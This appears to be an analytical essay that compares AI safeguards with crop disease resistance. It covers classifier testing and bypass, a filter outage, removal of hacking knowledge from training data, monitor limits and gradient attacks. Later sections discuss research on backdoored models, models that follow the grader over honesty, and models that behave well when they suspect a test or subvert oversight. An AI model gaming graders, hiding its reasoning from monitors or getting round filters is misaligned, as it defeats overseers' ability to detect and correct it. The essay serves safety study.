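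At least one experiment has shown such a joint failure. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not remove the hidden behaviour, even together.

### Filters around the model

Dung and Mai leave out filters and monitors, which make up most of the publicly documented safeguards in use. They consider these methods promising additions because the methods work very differently from training.

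The usual filter is a classifier, a smaller program that estimates whether a text is dangerous. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the model's answer. The two are partly independent, because the output classifier can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

A filter also has to let ordinary users work. Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous, and that a filter flags 99 per cent of dangerous requests and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. If the company refuses every flagged request, nearly all the requests it refuses will be harmless, so it has a reason to make the filter less sensitive.

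Developers can reduce this problem by giving flagged requests a less capable answer instead of none. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the launch announcement. A user with a harmless question still gets help, so the company can presumably use a more sensitive classifier. A dangerous request goes to a model that may refuse and that has less knowledge in any case. But if the classifier misses the request, the stronger model receives it as usual.

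In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. An incident at Anthropic shows that developers also need to check whether their safeguards are running.

### Two safeguards, one setting

The clearest public case of a shared failure is a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, which involved no attacker. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that vetted these people did not screen them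 adequately.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking requests and the system from logging them for review. Review is a separate safeguard that should reveal when blocking has failed, but this one setting disabled both. When *Yr15* failed, farmers could see rust on the leaves within weeks, but the classifier failure left no visible sign for 11 months.

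Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. This result is fairly reassuring, but it depends on what a single model could detect in old transcripts.

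The failure also shows that testing a classifier alone can mislead. Even a classifier that stopped every attack in testing would not have protected anyone on these platforms, because it wasn't running there.

### How long filters hold under expert testing

The most direct public evidence on durability comes from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the company's February 2026 goal of building an internal testing method at least as good as the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme. The company was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027 and reached the goal on 6 October 2026.

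The comparison covered all 24 combinations of eight bounty challenges and three generations of the biological weapons classifiers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system's tests took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties, which ran between April and September 2026, stayed open for weeks or months.

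| | Human testers | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | 24 to 48 hours |
| Better result | 0 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Equal result | 1 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

How durable a filter appears therefore depends heavily on how it is tested. A company that had only the bounty results might have thought its classifiers stronger than they were, because the automated system found more substantial weaknesses in two days than people had found in months. Breeders have the same problem when they test a variety in a region without the matching pathogen strain.

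However, the hours measure how long the tests ran, not how long the classifiers resisted attack, and a weakness may have appeared early or late in the testing. The published result also gives one total for all three generations. Separate results would be more useful because they could show whether newer classifiers withstand the same testing better than older ones did.

These tests covered only the classifiers, so they don't measure how often someone would get past the classifiers, the model's own training and the company's account checks together. They do show that automation can make attacks on one layer much faster. If attackers get similar tools, a safeguard's record against human testers will be a poor guide to how well it will hold up. Developers can also use the tools first and repair the weaknesses they find, although each repair is only as general as the examples they train it on.

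### Removing knowledge from an open model

Such filters run on the developer's computers, so they give no protection if someone steals the model and runs a copy elsewhere. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

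A company that publishes a model's weights gives everyone such a copy and cannot recall it afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during the later stages of training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

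Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software and allowed three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of the two other models in the table.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 per cent |
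| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5 per cent |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But this 9.5-point drop in the score reversed only about a sixth of the 57.2-point gain since Kimi K3.

Extra attempts could make up for a loss of that size. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the scores would correspond to a chance of about 54 per cent with the material and 43 per cent without it. The released model would then need between four and five attempts to match the other version's result in three. Real attempts at one task are not independent, because some tasks are too hard for the model, so the true number could be higher. Even so, removing the material is a much weaker barrier than a filter that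 blocks the request.

The effect may have been small because hacking is largely a skill. Someone who understands how programs work can often discover how they fail, and the model kept all its general programming training. A recipe for a particular weapon is more self-contained, so it may be easier to leave out. The timing of the filtering may also matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments filtered the data from the start.

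The comparison is still unusually informative because the two versions differ mainly in one safeguard, and few public results from commercial models isolate a safeguard's effect this way. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison. However, it measures only how much the removal reduces the ability at release, not how quickly someone could restore the ability by training a downloaded copy on the missing material.

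### Monitors

A monitor watches what an AI system does and alerts people or stops the system if something looks wrong. The simplest kind reads the system's actions, answers and written reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers don't understand their limits well, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

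There are early signs that newer models' written reasoning gives monitors less information, even if no attacker has learned anything new and the monitors themselves have not changed. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

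This resembles erosion more than breakdown, but progress in the models themselves causes it, whereas a crop does not usually undermine its own resistance. A developer would have to retest the monitor with every new model, because results from the previous model might overstate how well the monitor works on the new one.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which Lindsey leads, is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. Some translate that activity into text, and the company already runs monitors of this kind in production. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

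Monitors that read a model's internal activity could still be valuable as a second line of defence alongside monitors that read its written reasoning. The internal activity may contain information that the written reasoning leaves out, so the two kinds of monitor should not always miss the same things. The benefit of combining them depends on how strongly their misses are correlated, which developers would need to measure on realistic cases of misbehaviour. Such cases are hard to collect if the monitors are also the main way of finding them.

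### How much a short record can show

Only 17 months after Anthropic introduced such classifiers, its automated tests covered three generations of them, so a new generation must have arrived at least every nine months or so on average. Hardly any of these safeguards has had time to qualify as durable under Johnson's definition.

Suppose a classifier has no known failures in the nine months before the company replaces it. If the chance of failure is the same every month, a classifier with an average lifetime of three months would still have a 5 per cent chance of surviving that long. Nine months without a known failure is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would have lasted for years, and weaker still if few skilled people tried to break it.

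Combining many safeguards would help, as combining many varieties did in the German wheat trials. Under the same assumption, the estimate is

average lifetime = total months in service / number of failures

If five generations of safeguards were in use for a total of 40 months, including the months for the three that never failed, and the other two failed, the estimated lifetime would be 20 months per failure. This calculation needs the dates on which each safeguard entered service, failed or was replaced, and a consistent definition of failure. With only two failures, the estimate would be very uncertain.

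Companies have reasons not to publish all of this, since a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers and a bad record could drive away customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which disclosed the classifier gap, was published with redactions. It also states many of its conclusions in words rather than numbers, such as that safeguards are "likely" to mitigate one kind of harm and "somewhat likely" to mitigate another, so outsiders cannot combine them into an overall probability. But the report also revealed an embarrassing 11-month failure, so the disclosures are not simply advertising. Amodei's essay proposes legislation that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to employees', which could make the record more complete.

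Reports of misuse have a different bias, because companies can report only what they notice. In September 2026, for example, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* covered Anthropic's announcement that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Such cases show that the safeguards sometimes work, but not how many other cases they missed.

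Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all see, and their solution could in principle work here. If two independent monitors search the same traffic, the total number of cases is roughly

(cases found by monitor A × cases found by monitor B) / cases found by both

Suppose monitor A finds 40 cases, monitor B finds 30, and 12 cases appear in both sets. The estimated total is 100. Together the monitors have found 58, so about 42 are missing. If 24 cases appear in both sets, the estimated total falls to 50, of which only four are missing. The monitors may be very good, or they may both catch the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones, in which case the true total could still be 100 or more.

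## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

On a farm, the pathogen adapts while the plant stays the same. For an AI system, it is less obvious what adapts. It could be people who search for inputs that get past a safeguard, but later training also puts pressure on a safety property, and a model that pursues its own goals might too. A lesson from wheat can apply to one of these pressures and be misleading about another.

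### People who look for a way past

Attackers are the closest match to the pathogen, because they try many inputs, keep the ones that work and pass them on. The safeguard stays the same while the attacks change, much as a wheat variety keeps its genes while the rust evolves.

However, success means something different for an attacker than for a pathogen. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce, and Schrom and colleagues note that a pathogen may spread less if it kills its host too quickly. Computer attackers usually have another goal, such as stealing data or disabling a particular machine, and spreading is only a means to it. A person who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer and may not care whether the method works again.

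### Training that changes the model

Training changes the model itself, whereas the wheat had not changed when *Yr15* failed. In this respect, training resembles breeding more than disease. British breeders once unknowingly made wheat more susceptible to Septoria, and a developer who trained a model to program better might similarly weaken its honesty without anyone attacking it.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such side effects of reinforcement learning with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait changes by

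Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

In this equation, which biologists call the Price equation, the first term is a covariance. It is positive if training tends to favour answers that show the trait. The second term is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. A trait can therefore become more or less common even if the reward isn't based on it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that earn higher or lower reward.

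Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers warn the user about a risk, and that each training step makes those answers 1 per cent less likely because shorter answers receive slightly higher reward. The first step lowers the share by 0.2 percentage points, which is too small a change for most tests to detect. After 100 steps, the share is about 7 per cent.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter model as it was being trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions of the training included hints from a user, which were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and only correct answers were rewarded. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes in how much a wrong hint swayed the model.

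This agreement is less significant than it seems, because the equation holds for any change in probabilities. It can account for a drift once somebody has measured the covariance, but it gives no reason to expect safety properties to drift downwards in general. It does explain how a safety property could decline slowly without an attacker.

Training can also favour a strategy that defeats its purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether models follow the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model's behaviour does not show which of them it follows. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set,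 the two were swapped.

They did this with versions saved early and late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
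| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 programming tests, though more in some than in others. These versions had no safety training, so the figures reflect a pressure that training creates, not the failure of a safeguard in a released product.

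Højmark and colleagues argue that this tendency may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants scores as well as one that shares the developer's intentions. More varied training might encourage it. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which an AI system can learn a separate skill for each training task or reason in general about how to earn reward. If the general strategy starts with an advantage and carries over well from task to task, it can become dominant as more kinds of task are added, even if it was very rare at first. The author warns that several assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that progress with one approach never helps the other.

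Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could eventually replace guesses about how much a training run favours reward-seeking.

Varied resistance in crops usually slows pathogens' adaptation. McDonald and Linde favour mixtures and rotations of resistance genes because each gene then selects for different mutants. If the toy model is right, variety among training tasks instead favours a strategy that works on all of them. The nearest parallel to such a strategy in crops is probably a generally aggressive pathogen strain.

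### A model with goals of its own

A model might also seek a grader's approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several related motives and argues that reward-seeking has no special status among them.

The crop comparison is of little use when the attacker is part of the system that the safeguards are meant to protect. Such an attacker might know what the safeguards are and could behave well whenever it suspected a test, whereas growing in a trial plot does not make wheat more resistant to rust. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples of models that recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test and answered accordingly.

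It is still unclear how strongly current training encourages models to work against their safeguards. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced in November that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They plan to examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning involved.

### Where the comparison holds

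The comparison works best for human attackers. The more land a resistance gene covers, the more a strain gains by overcoming it. Similarly, people have more reason to look for a way past a filter that five companies use, because one method gives access to all five sets of products. A safeguard that few products use may then look durable simply because few people have tried to break it. Schrom and colleagues describe something similar in human immunity. People carry different versions of the genes that determine which parts of a pathogen their bodies recognise, and rare versions can have an advantage because pathogens have not adapted to them.

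Identical copies also fail together, and this problem is more extreme in AI because copies of a model are exactly alike, while fields of one wheat variety differ in soil, weather and sowing date. Failure can also spread faster in AI. According to Schrom and colleagues, a biological virus needs at least several hours to travel halfway around the world, but malicious software can do so almost instantly. A prompt that gets past a model's safety training can spread just as quickly.

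Attackers also share and combine methods, as pathogens share and combine genes. McDonald and Linde consider pathogens that reproduce both sexually and asexually the most dangerous. Sexual reproduction creates new combinations of genes, and asexual reproduction then copies the best ones unchanged. Attackers can likewise combine one person's disguise with another's opening line, then post the finished prompt for others to copy word for word.

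The most useful parallel is masking. A strong filter can hide a weak model, just as strong R genes hid Vertifolia's poor background resistance. Suppose a filter misses one attack in 1,000, and a new model fails against 10 per cent of attacks where the old one failed against 1 per cent. If the filter and the model fail independently, 10,000 test attacks would produce an average of 0.1 successes against the old system and one against the new, too few to tell the two apart. With the filter off, the same attacks would produce about 100 successes against the old model and 1,000 against the new one. Developers should therefore test each safeguard with the others switched off, as well as the whole system.

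### Blind and directed search

Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012), in *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution*, modelled how a host can benefit from the fact that mutations arise without regard to their effects. The host in their model relies on two internal signals, and an adversary can raise or lower either one without knowing what they do. Under a simple control system, each correct change helps the adversary. Under a complex one, changing either signal alone hurts the adversary, and only the right pair of changes helps it.

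If N is the size of the adversary's population and μ its mutation rate, the simple system holds for about

1 / (μ√N)

generations. In a small population, the complex system holds for about

e^((N − 1)δ) / μ

generations, where δ is the disadvantage of changing only one signal. With 400 individuals, a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and a disadvantage of 1 per cent, the simple system lasts about 5,000 generations and the complex one about 5.4 million.

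Chastain and colleagues also prove that a host can make the search exponentially longer by adding signals, while its control system becomes more complex only in proportion to the number of signals. But a very large population produces double mutants almost immediately, and the complex system can then fail sooner than the simple one.

An adversary who understands a filter well enough to know which pair of changes will defeat it can make both at once, without searching or going through the intermediate steps that would stop a pathogen. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, summarises research on contests between such adversaries and defenders, including spam filtering and fraud detection. Adversaries deliberately exploit whatever pattern a defence relies on, so developers who only retrain on the latest attacks cannot prevent new ones.

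An attacker with a copy of the weights can search more efficiently by using the gradient calculation from training to find how to adjust every part of an input, or every weight, to make a harmful answer more likely. If an attack needs 10,000 small changes, testing them one at a time takes about 10,000 trials. One gradient calculation takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once, and it gives a direction for all 10,000 changes together, though the attacker may need to repeat it.

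An attacker who can see a classifier's gradients can use them to shift all of its weak signals at once. This is the strongest reason to doubt that many small mechanisms protect a model the way many genes protect a crop. It applies less to attackers using a commercial chatbot, who cannot see the gradients and have to learn from the model's answers.

Natural selection is a blind search, but it can still be efficient. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) show in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* that selection is, in the long run, an optimal method for the basic problem that evolving populations face. Pathogens are presumably at a disadvantage because they adapt only through differences in how many offspring their variants leave, whereas a person attacking an AI system can also read about the defence, inspect it or ask someone who built it.

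### What success costs the attacker

If virulence makes a strain less fit on plants without the resistance gene, farmers can recover some of the gene's protection by not planting crops that carry it for a while. For example, a strain that leaves 5 per cent fewer offspring than its rivals would fall from half the population to 1 per cent in about 90 generations, or roughly five seasons at 17 generations per season. But virulence doesn't always reduce fitness. It did in the pepper virus, but apparently not in the banana fungus.

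An attack method saved in a file remains available even when nobody uses it. If a developer withdrew a filter for a year and then restored it unchanged, the old attacks would probably still work. Resting a safeguard therefore seems much less promising than resting a resistance gene.

McDonald and Linde suggest choosing resistance genes that force a large loss of fitness on any strain that overcomes them. Developers may be able to do something similar by preferring safeguards that leave an attacker with a worse answer even after a successful attack, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Restoring that knowledge takes data, computing power and skill, but nobody else has to repeat the work if the first person to do it publishes the retrained model.

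Computer engineers also make attacks harder by changing the target. Schrom and colleagues describe address-space randomisation, which most current operating systems use. It changes where a program keeps things in memory, so an attacker cannot rely on finding them in the same place. A developer could similarly vary which of several filters checks each request. An attack shared between people would then work less reliably, though anyone who could keep trying would eventually reach the weakest filter.

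### Repair and recall

A new wheat takes about ten years to develop, but a developer can sometimes change a filter in days. Durability therefore matters less for a filter than for a resistance gene, provided that someone notices the failure. If a defence fails repeatedly and someone repairs it each time, the share of time it spends broken is

repair time / (average time until failure + repair time)

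where repair time includes the time needed to notice the problem. The table uses invented but plausible figures, apart from the 11 months, which is how long Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractor platforms.

| Defence | Time until failure | Time to notice and repair | Share of time broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance gene with no replacement ready | 30 years | 10 years | 25 per cent |
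| Filter with a quick repair | 90 days | 3 days | 3 per cent |
| Filter whose failure goes unnoticed | 90 days | 11 months | 79 per cent |

A filter that fails every three months can thus leave less of a gap than a gene that lasts 30 years. The third row suggests that a developer may gain more by detecting failures sooner than by building a filter that lasts somewhat longer. Li adds that a repair often redirects attackers to another weakness, so the next failure may come sooner than the last.

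When a crop variety's resistance fails, farmers can sow a different variety the next year, and their losses give them a reason to do so. Released model weights can't be repaired this way, because a safer release doesn't change the copies already downloaded. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep using an old copy, and can choose the least protected model available. Li draws on economic work on irreversible decisions to argue that uncertainty makes it valuable to keep one's options open. A developer who delays release can still publish the weights later.

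### When one success is enough

Wheat with good partial resistance still produces a harvest in a bad rust year. Partial resistance can even stop an epidemic. If each infection causes 1.5 new ones and a better variety lowers this to 0.9, the disease dies out, although individual plants can still become infected. The benefit comes from slowing the pathogen's reproduction, and it has no equivalent in AI safety when a single successful attack does the damage.

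If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one success reaches 50 per cent after 693 attempts. The table gives the results for 10,000 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100 | Almost 100 per cent |
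| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 99.995 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 0.0001 per cent | 0.01 | 1 per cent |

For frequent, minor harms, such as rude answers, the middle column is the one that matters. A safeguard that cuts the success rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent prevents nine-tenths of the harm, and if it weakens gradually, the harm increases gradually. This is close to the farmer's situation, so the case for slow decline carries over well.

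For a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens, the last column is the relevant one. The same improvement, from 1 per cent of attacks succeeding to 0.1 per cent, barely changes the risk, because at least one success is nearly certain either way. To bring the risk of any success down to 1 per cent, the safeguard has to stop all but one attack in a million.

At that level, a gradual decline does matter. If the success rate rises tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the risk of catastrophe rises from 1 to 9.5 per cent. But with only 0.1 successes expected, there will probably be no incident to warn anyone. Farmers have time to respond to a gradual decline partly because they can see the disease getting worse, whereas a developer who relies on incidents may see nothing until the catastrophe.

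Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 attempts consist of 100 different ideas, each tried 100 times, and an idea works either every time or never. If one idea in 1,000 works, the expected number of successes is still 10, but the chance of at least one falls to 9.5 per cent. Any successes would come in a batch, as happens when people share a working prompt.

Someone who gets an answer past the safeguards may still fail to cause a catastrophe, because they lack the materials or skill or because the police intervene. If 0.1 per cent of attempts got past the safeguards, and only one in 1,000 of those led to disaster, the combined risk from 10,000 attempts would be about 1 per cent. A moderately good safeguard can therefore be worth having against catastrophic misuse, as long as other strong obstacles stay in place.

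### The case for a single mechanism

Developers can specify a single mechanism precisely, test it thoroughly and see when it fails. If a filter stops all of n independent test attacks, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million attacks without a failure, which is feasible for an automated test of one component. Ten mechanisms that may interact are much harder to understand, because there are 1,023 combinations in which at least one is working.

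The failure of a single mechanism may also be obvious enough to prompt a fast response, as when AHDB warned farmers about *Yr15* within weeks. The barley gene *mlo* shows that one mechanism can last for decades if it is hard enough to overcome.

Test results apply only to attacks like the ones tested, which weakens this argument. *Yr15* had an excellent test record and still failed. Testing three million variations on known attacks would likewise reveal little about a new kind of attack. An obvious failure is also useful only if the first few cases do limited damage. When the potential harm is catastrophic, a system that depends on one mechanism needs strong evidence that the mechanism will hold, and tests alone can hardly provide it.

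### The case for many mechanisms

When protection comes from many mechanisms, losing one need not remove all of it. Suppose that five independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, so that together they let through one in 100,000. If one stops working, the other four let through one in 10,000. A single safeguard that also misses one in 100,000 lets every attack through when it stops working. The developer of the five-part system has time to find and repair the broken safeguard before the others fail.

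The first difficulty with the comparison is whether defenses fail independently. An attacker is more likely than a pathogen to make several defenses fail together, because the attacker can deliberately look for a weakness they share, such as a final step common to many refusal mechanisms.

The time to respond also helps little if the developer doesn't know that a safeguard has failed. In the example of five safeguards, 10,000 attacks would succeed an average of 0.1 times with all five working and once with four, so the developer could easily lose a second safeguard before noticing that the first had gone. Masking occurs here too, because the more protection the remaining safeguards give, the longer a broken one can stay hidden.

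A gradual loss of resistance should be easier to measure in AI than in wheat, where the weather can hide it. A developer can keep an old model and run the same attacks on the old and new versions. If 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed against the old model and 130 against the new one, the developer can also examine the individual attacks that newly succeed.

But a fixed set of attacks goes out of date, as AHDB's older yellow rust results did. Developers therefore need new attacks to estimate the current risk and old ones to detect changes in the model. Using both would still not be enough for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because its scores could stay the same while its behaviour in ordinary use got worse.
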